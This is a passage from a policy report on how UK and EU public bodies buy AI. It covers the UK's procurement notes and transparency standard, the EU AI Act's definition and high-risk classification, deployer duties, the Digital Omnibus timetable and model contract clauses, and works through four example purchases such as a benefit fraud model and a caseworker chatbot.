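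The totals are rough, because the firm searched contract descriptions for words such as "AI" and "ChatGPT". The biggest contract it found pays consultants to train civil servants in AI, leadership and management. Yet the search missed a £240 million contract between Palantir and the Ministry of Defence, whose description contained none of the keywords. Researchers have few better options, because there is no official definition or register of AI purchases.

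### The 2026 note on national security

*PPN 025* (2026), issued by the Cabinet Office in June, is the only new note with a requirement triggered by AI. It binds the same kinds of central body as Note 017. These bodies must check their planned purchases for any that matter to national security in four sectors, including AI, and discuss those early with the department responsible for that sector.

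According to the *Guidance to Procurement Policy Note 025* (2026), the AI trigger is £5 million or more of spending on any of these:

- AI hardware, such as chips and data centres
- AI in critical national infrastructure
- AI that handles sensitive or personal information

Buyers must include estimates of usage-based charges over the contract's expected life, so a cheap chatbot with a large bill for use could qualify.

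The note requires no safety tests for the third category, even though the category sounds like a safeguard for the public. Under the note, officials should consider supply risks and whether to use the national security exemption in the Procurement Act. The exemption can remove some or all of the Act's requirements on competition and transparency. Officials have to justify it case by case, keep a written record and respect trade agreements, and the laws on data and equality still apply. Even so, a large purchase of AI that handles people's medical or financial records could have fewer public notices than a small one.

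### Is guidance enough?

Ministers have defended a flexible approach as "pro-innovation", and the case for it is reasonable. AI products change faster than Parliament can legislate, and the government has already revised the ATRS several times. A department buying meeting software needs very different checks from one buying a tool to score detainees, and a single rule could easily get those checks wrong. Answering three questions also costs small suppliers less than complying with a document like GSA's LLM clause. The best argument is that general law doesn't define AI, so a supplier can't avoid its obligations by claiming that a product falls outside the definition.

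Critics answer that general law takes effect too late and depends on people finding out what happened. Bridges won only after the police had scanned the public's faces. In September 2026, the campaigners at Open Rights Group complained in *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* that AI systems receive too little scrutiny when public bodies buy them. Three MPs from different parties supported their call for regulation. Sanchez-Graells doubts that procurement can do a regulator's job while the UK has no general rules on AI.

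The history of the ATRS supports the critics on one point, which is that guidance can help a willing official work out which questions to ask but seems to do little for a department that would rather not ask them. The ATRS had 33 records three years after its launch, and most of the growth came after the government made publication compulsory, tied it to funding and chased departments. When an MP asked in November 2025 what transparency conditions apply to AI that departments buy from companies, the reply in Murray (2025), in *Public Sector*, began with the ATRS, the part that departments have to follow.

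### The four purchases under UK rules

Assume that a central government department makes each purchase in late 2026.

| Purchase | Should the supplier answer "yes" to Note 017's delivery question? | Does the department owe an ATRS record? | Which general duties matter most? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: office suite with writing assistant | Yes | Not for ordinary office use | Data protection |
| B: benefit fraud model | Yes | Yes | Data protection, equality, automated decisions |
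| C: staff chatbot, later an agent | Yes | Not at first; probably after the upgrade | Data protection, contract changes |
| D: eligibility calculator | Probably not | Probably, but "complex" is undefined | Automated decisions, data protection, equality |

The ATRS policy excludes civil servants' ad hoc use of LLMs such as Microsoft Copilot to transcribe and summarise meetings, but it covers a tool that summarises submissions from the public for officials who then make decisions. For Purchase A, the department therefore probably has to produce an ATRS record if caseworkers routinely run claims through the assistant. It must also approve the assistant for official use before staff use it, under the policy in a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Culture, Media and Sport*.

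Purchase B falls under the ATRS because it scores claims as part of a wider process, whatever the investigator does afterwards. The department needs a data protection impact assessment, and after the Bridges case it would be unwise to sign without evidence on how often the model wrongly flags different groups. An investigator makes the final decision, but the payment hold is automatic. If losing several weeks' money counts as a significant effect, which seems likely, claimants are entitled to know about the hold and challenge it. If the contract is worth £5 million or more, the department should also talk to DSIT under the June note.

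The chatbot in Purchase C starts as an internal tool and needs no record. Once it sends messages to claimants it interacts directly with the public, and once it changes their case files it may influence decisions about them. The department then has to publish a record and review its data protection assessment. Under the Procurement Act, it may also have to hold a new competition if the upgrade materially changes the scope of the contract, unless the original contract clearly provided for the change. That gives the commercial team a reason to look at the new powers, but Note 017 contains no instruction to do so, or to ask what the AI Security Institute, the government's own testing body, has found out about the underlying model.

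Britain and the US differ most on Purchase D, which falls outside the American AI duties. The calculator refuses people money without meaningful human involvement, so the British rules on automated decisions apply in full, and any household that loses its allowance can demand that a person review its case. The department very probably needs an impact assessment too. It must also publish a transparency record if a long set of eligibility rules counts as a "complex algorithm". Publishing one is the safer course because the tool decides who receives a benefit. But British councils handle much of the help with housing costs, and if a council buys the calculator, both Note 017 and the ATRS are voluntary.

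## Which purchases count as AI, and as high-risk, in the EU?

The EU's AI Act is product law, like the EU's legislation on toys, lifts and medical devices. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that it applies to providers, wherever they are based, that place AI systems on the market or put them into service in the EU. A ministry that buys such a system is a customer like any other, and a ministry that builds one for its own staff is a provider. The Act has no minimum contract value and no exclusion for common commercial products, but it excludes AI solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

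Agency officials decide whether a use is high-impact under OMB's memoranda, whereas the AI Act, as product law, has the provider first decide whether a system is high-risk, before the first sale and based on its intended purpose. That classification is the same throughout the EU. Buyers still need to understand the test, because a provider can misclassify a system and a buyer can make one high-risk by changing its purpose.

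### Seven elements, one of which does most of the work

Article 3(1) defines an AI system by seven elements:

1. It is machine-based.
2. It operates with some degree of autonomy.
3. It may adapt after deployment.
4. It has explicit or implicit objectives.
5. It infers from its input how to generate outputs.
6. Those outputs are things like predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
7. They can influence a physical or virtual environment.

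The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain each element of the definition. The Commission approved the draft text on 6 February 2025 and formally adopted it on 29 July. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

Most elements of the EU's definition of AI exclude very little. All software runs on machines, so the requirement that a system be machine-based excludes none of it. The word "may" makes adaptation optional, so a model that stopped learning before delivery can still count. The European Commission accepts a program as autonomous even if someone has to type in the data, provided it then produces the output by itself. The main limit is inference, which the Commission calls indispensable. Inference covers how developers built the system as well as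 what it does in use, so a system can qualify because it learned from data during development.

### When human-written rules count as AI

The Commission recognises two families of techniques that give a system the capacity to infer. The first is machine learning, used for example in spam filters and in fraud detectors trained on labelled transactions. The second is logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which people write down facts and rules, and an "inference engine" combines them to reach conclusions about a new case. The Commission's example is an early expert system for medical diagnosis, which encodes the knowledge of many doctors and applies it to a patient's symptoms.

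OMB's note in M-25-21 would exclude that expert system, since its behaviour comes only from rules that people defined. The EU definition is broader on this point, but recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems that rest on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The Act seems to distinguish a program that carries out steps its programmers laid down from one that determines which rules to combine.

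That distinction is slight, and the guidelines don't apply it consistently. They count medical expert systems as AI but elsewhere mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. They list search methods among AI techniques but exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions. An official buying a modern rules engine, which stores legal conditions separately and reasons over them, could find support in the guidelines for classifying it as either AI or non-AI.

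### Software the Commission leaves out

The clearest exclusion is basic data processing, such as a database filter, an ordinary spreadsheet, or a dashboard that charts sales without recommending anything. The Commission also excludes classical heuristics, which are predefined shortcuts for finding a good enough answer, and gives a chess program as an example. It excludes very simple predictions too, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

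The remaining group consists of systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation, such as machine learning that accelerates a weather simulation or allocates a satellite's bandwidth. In this group, the European Commission names linear and logistic regression as established methods that fall outside the definition of AI. Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome by fitting weights to past cases, and organisations have long used it to score people for credit or fraud. A supplier could therefore argue that a simple fraud score isn't AI.

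The argument is weak because the examples in that passage are about making calculations faster, and the same guidelines treat fraud detection trained on labelled data as AI. But the supplier can still quote the wording. The supplier can also quote the Commission's suggestion that long-established use can indicate mere data processing, although a method's age has no bearing on whom it might harm. OMB avoids the problem by telling agencies that no system is "too simple to qualify".

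### The two routes to high-risk status

According to the Commission, the Act imposes no duties for most AI systems. It imposes the heaviest duties for high-risk systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product must need a third-party safety assessment. Software that a public hospital buys to read scans will often fall under Article 6(1), because it may be a medical device.

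The Digital Omnibus, the amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, narrowed this route. A safety component is now one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains in its recitals that the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk. For example, software that decides where an empty lift should wait would now normally be exempt, but software that stops the doors closing on a passenger would still count as a safety component.

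The Omnibus also moved machinery to a different part of Annex I, the Act's list of product laws, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An AI-controlled robot in a municipal recycling plant can still be high-risk, but most of the Act's requirements no longer apply to it directly.

Article 6(2) is the route that matters more to public buyers. It makes a system high-risk if the provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the amended text, shows how many of the listed uses belong mainly to governments:

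- **Benefits and services:** judging whether someone is eligible for essential public benefits, including healthcare, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them; also classifying emergency calls and dispatching help
- **Policing:** assessing the risk that someone will offend or become a victim, judging the reliability of evidence, profiling people during investigations, and lie detection
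- **Migration:** assessing the risk a traveller poses, helping to examine asylum, visa and residence applications, and identifying people at borders
- **Justice:** helping courts to research facts and law and apply the law to a case
- **Education:** deciding admissions, marking work, choosing a student's level and watching for cheating in tests
- **Employment:** recruiting staff, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and monitoring performance
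- **Critical infrastructure:** safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity

The list also includes remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist, but not checking a traveller's face against their own passport. The new limits on safety components apply throughout the Act, so they affect infrastructure purchases too. A city that buys AI to shorten queues at traffic lights has to find out whether a fault could cause a crash or only a delay.

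Where Annex III refers to public authorities, it also covers bodies acting on their behalf, so a system stays on the list when a contractor runs it for the government. Other EU or national law may still forbid a listed use.

Annex III's list is exhaustive, whereas in the US a use can be high-impact even if it isn't on OMB's list. For example, the European Commission doesn't count tax remission as a public benefit, so AI that decides who receives it falls outside the benefits entry, even if the money matters just as much to the household. The Commission can add uses only within the eight areas Annex III already names.

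### A human reviewer doesn't change the category

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat human review very differently from OPM. Under the draft, human involvement does not affect whether Annex III covers a system, because it cannot change the system's purpose. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from high-risk status.

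A tool that ranks job applicants for an official to review can fall outside the American category under OPM's reading. The EU classifies the same tool as high-risk because recruitment is on its list, even if the official reviews the files carefully.

### The Article 6(3) exemptions

A system on the Annex III list can still escape high-risk status if it poses no significant risk, including because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. Article 6(3) sets out four conditions, and meeting one is enough. The provider doesn't have to do a separate assessment of risk. The European Commission says the conditions need a narrow reading and gives examples on both sides:

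| Condition | Example that could be exempt | Example that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by year group | Scoring documents or marking them "less useful" |
| Improving completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed eligibility checks for quality control | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
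| Preparatory task | Giving a caseworker references to relevant laws | Recommending a result in a particular case |

None of the four exemptions applies if the system profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances, reliability or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age isn't necessarily profiling, and neither is assessing whether a shipping container breaks customs rules. But a tool that checks hiring decisions for inconsistencies profiles people if it evaluates the recruiters. Many of the government uses in Annex III are meant to evaluate individuals, so this rule keeps many of them in the high-risk category.

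The Commission is more willing to exempt language tools. It would exempt AI that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, on the grounds that the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. It would also exempt AI that translates benefit applications. These examples fit poorly with the principle that an exempt system must not influence the substance of a decision. A summary that leaves out one diagnosis can change the result, and an official who reads every report in full has little need of a summary. The exemption is safe only if the official checks the reports. The provider can include this requirement in its instructions but can't enforce it.

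### The provider's own assessment

No authority approves an exemption in advance. Under Article 6(4), the provider must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and give that documentation to a national authority on request. In the Commission's view, the document should describe the intended purpose, explain why Annex III covers the system and which condition applies, and show that the system doesn't profile anyone.

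The provider must also enter the exempted system in an EU database (Springlex, *Article 49 Registration*). The Omnibus kept this duty but dropped the requirements to summarise the provider's grounds and to list the member states where the system is available. The public entry should still identify the condition the provider relied on, without explaining why it applies. A buyer who wants the reasons should ask for the full assessment in the tender.

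The public learns least about exemptions in policing, migration and border control, where the state has the most power over people. Entries for these areas go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. They also omit the condition for the exemption, according to the version of Article 49 published by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy.

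Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, can re-examine a classification and order the provider to comply. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk rules. This is a stronger check than the American one, where the Chief AI Officer who can overrule a determination works for the agency that made it. However, it depends on an authority noticing the system.

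### How certain is a classification?

Article 6(5) gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on high-risk classification. It published a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the final version was due by the end of the year. As of early December, the Commission doesn't appear to have adopted it. Like the guidelines on the definition, the final text won't be binding. Providers still have some time, because the Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III systems to December 2027.

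One of the biggest remaining doubts is whether products sold for almost any purpose count as high-risk. Under the draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that it may be hard to overcome for providers who mention recruitment or public sector decisions in their marketing.

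### Classifying the four purchases

The writing assistant in Purchase A is an AI system because it infers how to generate text, but the ordinary typing and spreadsheet functions around it are not. No embedded-product exclusion applies, so the only question is whether the assistant is high-risk. It probably isn't high-risk if the vendor consistently describes it as a tool for drafting and summarising and excludes the uses in Annex III. It is high-risk if the vendor advertises it for shortlisting job applicants. Under the draft, it could also be high-risk if the vendor simply promises help "with any task", though that would be a surprising result for an office suite and may not remain in the final text.

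Purchase B is the easiest to classify because the Commission's draft describes almost the same system, in which AI flags benefit applications for possible fraud and a human case handler then takes over. The system is high-risk because flagging can delay or suspend a payment. None of the exemptions applies, since predicting whether a claimant is dishonest is profiling. Annex III's exception for detecting financial fraud covers only the entry on creditworthiness.

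Purchase C, the chatbot, is an AI system however it is used. Whether it is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, even though the underlying model stays the same. It isn't high-risk if its documents consistently limit it to internal procedures and drafting. In the Commission's examples, a chatbot that gives caseworkers general references to benefits law is exempt because it does a preparatory task. One that finds an applicant's age in the file is also exempt, as long as the caseworker reviews the information. One that answers legal questions about whether a particular applicant qualifies is high-risk, even though the caseworker makes the final decision.

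Whether the system is high-risk after the upgrade a year later also depends on the actions it takes. An agent that only files incoming documents in fixed folders may still be doing a narrow procedural task. If the new purpose includes refusing claims or stopping payments, the system is high-risk. The vendor can't avoid this by splitting the work among several exempt components, because the European Commission would assess linked agents together if they jointly influence a decision.

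Obligations also depend on who changes the chatbot's purpose. If the vendor offers the new functions and rewrites its instructions, it must classify the system again. The agency may take on a provider's obligations if it connects the chatbot to its case files for a high-risk purpose that the vendor never intended. Separate rules apply to the underlying general-purpose model, based on what the model can do rather than how the agency plans to use it.

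Purchase D probably isn't an AI system, because the calculator only follows fixed instructions written by people. If it were one, its purpose would make it high-risk, since the Commission lists housing benefits among essential public benefits and the calculator decides who is eligible. The classification therefore depends on how the supplier built it. If the supplier replaced the fixed instructions with an inference engine that derives answers from the same legal conditions, the purchase could go from carrying no duties under the Act to carrying the full set, even though households would get the same answers. Adding machine learning to read scanned payslips might matter less than it would in the US, because the recitals give converting documents into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task.

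## What must EU public buyers and suppliers do for high-risk AI?

The AI Act divides the duties for a high-risk system between the provider, which develops and markets it, and the deployer, which uses it. A ministry that buys a finished system is normally the deployer. Most of these duties start in December 2027 or later, so a ministry signing a contract in December 2026 has to write much of what it needs from the supplier into the contract.

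### The provider's duties and the deployer's

Articles 8 to 15 set the requirements for a high-risk system, and the provider has to make sure that the system meets them. The deployer's main duties are in Article 26, which the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces in full. Many of the duties come in pairs:

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Identifies, reduces and tests for risks throughout the system's life | Monitors the system and suspends it if it may endanger health, safety or rights |
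| Data | Trains and tests on relevant, sufficiently representative data and checks them for bias | Makes sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Documents | Writes technical documentation and instructions for use | Follows the instructions |
| Logs | Builds in automatic recording of events | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assigns people with the competence, training, authority and support to do so |
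| Accuracy and security | Achieves an appropriate level and states it in the instructions | Reports serious incidents to the provider and the authorities |

Before selling the system, the provider also puts it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against these requirements. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists the accompanying formalities, including an EU declaration of conformity, registration and CE marking.

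For nearly all the uses in Annex III, the provider does this check itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, confirms that biometric systems are the only entry on the list that can involve an outside assessment body. A CE mark on a benefit fraud model therefore means that its developer has declared it compliant, possibly without anyone else having tested it.

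The provider writes the technical documentation as evidence for the authorities, and the buyer automatically receives only the instructions for use. The Omnibus lets small and mid-sized companies supply the documentation in a simplified form. A buyer that wants the full version has to ask for it in the tender.

Some of the deployer's duties go further than their American counterparts. Anyone who uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that it is being used. Under Article 86, people can also ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. Before using a high-risk system on workers, employers must inform the workers and their representatives.

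Police forces have extra duties when they search recorded footage for a suspect's face. They generally need authorisation, in advance or within 48 hours, from a judicial authority or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to review by a court. They can't take a decision with adverse legal effects based on the match alone.

AI Act Pilot, a compliance website, lists the maximum fine for breaking Article 26 as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether to fine its own public bodies, and how much, so a ministry may face a much smaller penalty than a company, or none.

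### When the buyer becomes the provider

A buyer can take on the provider's duties without meaning to. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, this happens when a deployer:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk

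A ministry that puts its own name on a supplier's fraud tool could meet the first condition without changing the software. In that case, a single clause in the contract can allocate the obligations differently.

It is harder to judge when a modification makes an agency the provider. A change is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. An agency that retrains a model on its own records every year might therefore become the provider, unless the original assessment allowed for retraining. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, published in June 2026 by the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported that the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising AI, was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Until they appear, the buyer should have the supplier describe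 planned updates in its conformity assessment.

Purchase C could meet the last condition after its upgrade if the agency lets the chatbot stop payments and the vendor never intended that use. The agency would then have to manage the risks, write the technical documentation and carry out the conformity assessment, even though it didn't build the product and knows little about how the underlying model was trained.

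The vendor must normally help by handing over documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for tests. The Omnibus spelled out these three kinds of help and made breaches punishable by fines. But the vendor doesn't have to provide any of them if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor can put this restriction in its standard terms, which may leave the agency with a provider's duties but no right to the documentation it needs to perform them. If the agency expects to upgrade the chatbot, the original contract should state who will classify and document the upgraded version.

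### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system may affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the duty applies to bodies governed by public law, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The duty covers the uses in Annex III other than critical infrastructure. A public hospital that buys software to read scans doesn't have to do this assessment if the software is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

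The assessment must describe:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people whom the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The deployer then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority on a template that the AI Office must develop. In similar cases, the deployer can reuse an earlier assessment or one by the provider. It must update the assessment when the facts change. Reuse saves work, but a provider doesn't know how many investigators an agency employs or how long it takes to handle complaints.

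Much of this overlaps with the data protection impact assessment that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires for high-risk uses of personal data. The Omnibus lets deployers cross-refer to that document or copy the relevant parts. However, the rights assessment must also cover harms that may involve no misuse of data, such as a family losing its income because a benefit was wrongly suspended.

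Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the deployer must abandon the system, and the authority doesn't have to approve the results. An agency could list serious risks, describe its complaints procedure and go ahead, provided the system met the Act's other requirements. The American impact assessment has a similar weakness because its independent reviewer has no veto, but the European one at least goes to an authority outside the agency, which can investigate. A public body can do more than Article 27 requires, such as consulting claimants, or decide after the assessment not to use the system.

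### Registration and Article 50

Article 49, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires a public authority to register itself and its use of most Annex III systems in the EU database before using them. The entry includes summaries of the rights assessment and any data protection assessment. Critical infrastructure systems are registered in national databases instead, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

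The restricted entries for policing, migration and border control leave out the summaries of the deployer's assessments.

If a public authority finds that the provider has not registered a high-risk system in the EU database, it must not use the system and must inform the provider or distributor. The rule is useful because an official can check the database in a few minutes, while checking the quality of training data takes experts. A buyer could also make registration a condition of accepting delivery.

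Article 50 imposes transparency duties based on what a system does, whether or not it is high-risk. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. They must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a way software can detect. Deployers must tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, and disclose deepfakes.

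Public bodies must disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. So in Purchase A, a press officer who checks and approves the assistant's draft doesn't need to label it. In Purchase C, the duty on chatbots matters once the agent starts writing to claimants, who may otherwise assume a caseworker sent the message.

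Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the Commission has also drafted guidelines on Article 50.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them because the technical standards that providers need weren't ready, and neither were many of the national authorities that supervise providers. According to CERRE, the Commission had proposed tying the start to when the standards became available, but Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates. Buyers can therefore plan around those dates even if the standards are late.

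| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on certain AI practices, and the duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026; bans on AI for sexual images of people without their consent and for child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III |
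| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems covered by EU product safety law |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | Duties for AI in the EU's own large databases, such as those for border control |

FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows the last two dates separately from the main ones, and buyers can easily miss them. The Act generally exempts older high-risk systems unless their design changes significantly after the main date. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the system has not changed.

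The exemption also covers some systems that public authorities have yet to buy, because the Omnibus goes by the date when the provider first sold or supplied one unit of that type and model. If a company sells a fraud model to one city in November 2027 and identical copies to ten others in 2029, none of the eleven copies has to meet the high-risk requirements until August 2030, even though the requirements apply to newer models from December 2027. A company therefore has a reason to launch before that date and leave the design unchanged. Buyers should ask when the first unit went on sale and what has changed since.

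The Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but not the section that contains the registration duty (Article 49). Still, an authority can hardly register a system as high-risk before the classification rules apply, so in practice the duty seems to start when the other high-risk duties do.

### Signing a contract in December 2026

A buyer that signs a contract now has to avoid the banned practices, take steps to support its staff's understanding of AI, and follow Article 50. The Omnibus weakened the staff duty, so deployers no longer have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The GDPR, equality law and national procurement law also apply in full. The requirements of Articles 8 to 15, the deployer's duties in Article 26 and the rights assessment don't yet bind anyone.

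Public contracts often last several years. A four-year contract signed in December 2026 ends in December 2030, four months after the deadline for older public systems to comply. If the supplier delivers the system before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, the agency could use it for most of the contract with no high-risk duties in force. Once those duties apply, the contract may not require the supplier to help the agency comply.

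The agency can avoid this by putting the duties in the contract. It should include them in the tender, while suppliers are still competing, because a supplier has less reason to agree after signing, and a large enough change to the contract could require a new competition.

### The model clauses

A community of public buyers supported by the European Commission published model contract clauses for buying AI in September 2023 and updated them in March 2025. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* includes a full version for high-risk AI, a light version for other AI and a commentary on both.

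Public buyers don't have to use the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). It describes itself as a working document that doesn't reflect an official position, and buyers use it at their own risk. Once the parties sign a contract that includes the clauses, however, the supplier has to comply with them, regardless of when the AI Act's own requirements take effect.

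The high-risk version follows Articles 9 to 15 closely, and then adds rights that the Act doesn't give a customer:

- The supplier must deliver the technical documentation along with the instructions for use, and the documentation must allow an outsider to judge whether the system complies.
- If the buyer asks, the supplier must test the system in the buyer's own environment before delivery.
- The supplier keeps the logs under its control for the whole contract and hands them over at the end.
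- The buyer can audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification, interview its staff, visit its premises and publish the conclusions.
- The supplier can't use the buyer's data for other purposes unless the contract allows it.

The buyer pays a reasonable fee for the supplier's help with an audit, but owes nothing if the audit finds a breach. A supplier that doesn't fix the defects in time is in default.

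The clauses also change who defines the system's purpose. Under the Act, the provider does, so it can limit its responsibilities by describing the product narrowly. The clauses define the purpose as the use the public body intends, as described in the contract and in the supplier's instructions and sales material. A supplier that signs the clauses can't later object that it never meant the product for benefit claims.

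Buyers can also attach the clauses to software that isn't AI. The annex describing the product says it can be "an algorithmic system that does not qualify as an AI System" under the Act. A housing authority could therefore attach them to the eligibility calculator in Purchase D and obtain documentation, tests and audits for a product that probably carries no duties under the Act.

Some valuable terms are optional, including help with the fundamental rights assessment, real-time access to logs, and information for explaining decisions to the people affected. That information can include source code and training data, so suppliers may well resist providing it. A buyer who deletes all the optional text will lose some of the terms it needs most under Articles 27 and 86.

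The light version requires more care, because an official who starts from it has to know the full version well enough to notice what is missing. When the clauses first came out, Sanchez-Graells pointed out in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the light version had no default terms on quality management, conformity assessment, corrective action or audits.

### The blank annexes

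Sanchez-Graells mainly criticises the clauses for containing hardly any technical requirements, and calls the article on accuracy and security "an empty shell". The supplier must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the annex meant to specify this contains only an instruction to describe the required levels. The annexes on transparency and human oversight are much the same, while the one on security mentions several kinds of attack but sets no standard for resisting them. The 2025 update barely changed this.

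He expects buyers with little expertise to refer to whatever technical standards exist or let the supplier propose the numbers, which would make the public body a "rule-taker". The few buyers skilled enough to fill in the annexes could probably have written similar clauses themselves. He thinks an independent authority should approve AI purchases and certify the standards behind them.

In a statement that Sanchez-Graells quotes, the Commission explained that buyers must adapt the clauses to each purchase and put payment, liability and intellectual property in the main agreement, so the clauses alone are not a complete contract. A single error limit for every system would be useless, because a rate that is tolerable in a tool for sorting mail could be disastrous in one that reads cancer scans.

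That argument justifies leaving out a universal number, but not leaving the annexes blank. The Commission could publish worked examples for common purchases, such as fraud models and recruitment tools, and let buyers adjust them. Sanchez-Graells suggests something similar, though he acknowledges that a good library of options would need substantial investment. Even without such a library, the clauses on audits, documents, logs and data work with few or no technical figures, so an inexperienced buyer is still better off with them than with the supplier's standard terms.

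A less obvious weakness is that the supplier decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A buyer who leaves the annexes blank would struggle to challenge that judgment.

### Will the new procurement law help?

On 9 September 2026, the European Commission proposed a Public Procurement Act. According to Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act* (2026), the Act would replace the three main procurement directives, which each country implements in its own law, with one regulation that applies directly. The Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act* mentions no duty specific to buying AI.

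Several general changes could still affect AI purchases. Buyers would have to consider security risks from planning to the end of the contract, including cyber-attacks, espionage and dependence on suppliers outside the EU. They could exclude bidders or terminate contracts if those risks materialised. *Tech businesses concerned about EU's upcoming procurement rules* (Borak, 2026) reports that technology groups fear the law would let authorities favour European suppliers on these grounds. These rules address supplier and security risks, but they would not prevent a secure, European-made fraud-detection model from flagging the wrong people.

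Buyers could also negotiate in every type of procedure, which would make it easier to agree on the technical annexes. Quality criteria would normally count for at least 30% of a bid's score. A benefits agency could use that share to reward a lower rate of false alarms, but the proposal wouldn't require it to.

The EU institutions aim to finish negotiating the law in the last quarter of 2027, according to the European Parliament's legislative tracker, *Public Procurement Act* (2026). The law therefore won't help anyone buying AI now.

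### Purchase B, from tender to use

Suppose a benefits agency in an EU country signs the contract for the fraud model in December 2026, with delivery planned for October 2027. If the supplier delivers on time, the model counts as an older system, and the high-risk duties don't apply until August 2030 unless its design changes significantly. If delivery is three months late, the duties apply from the first day. The agency can't be sure of on-time delivery, so it should write the tender as if the duties will apply.

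The agency attaches the high-risk clauses to the tender, along with the optional terms on the rights assessment and on explanations. It states the model's purpose, including the automatic hold on payments.

It then has to fill in the accuracy annex, where a single percentage would be misleading. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent. A model that catches 800 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims is right about 95% of the time. But it flags 4,950 honest claimants and 800 dishonest ones, so about 86% of the people whose payments it delays are honest. A model that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate. The annex should therefore limit the share of honest claimants whom the model flags, both overall and for each major group, and set a minimum for the share of fraud it catches.

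The training data come from the agency's own files, and the standard clause on data is written for a supplier with full access to them. If the agency restricts access for privacy reasons, it must arrange another way to check the data. If its investigators used to concentrate on certain neighbourhoods, the model would learn to do the same, and only the agency knows whether they did. The Omnibus allows both the supplier and the agency to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough and they follow strict safeguards.

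Before delivery, the supplier tests the model against the limits in the annex and completes its conformity assessment. Because the supplier does this assessment itself, the agency should run its own test on past claims the supplier has never seen.

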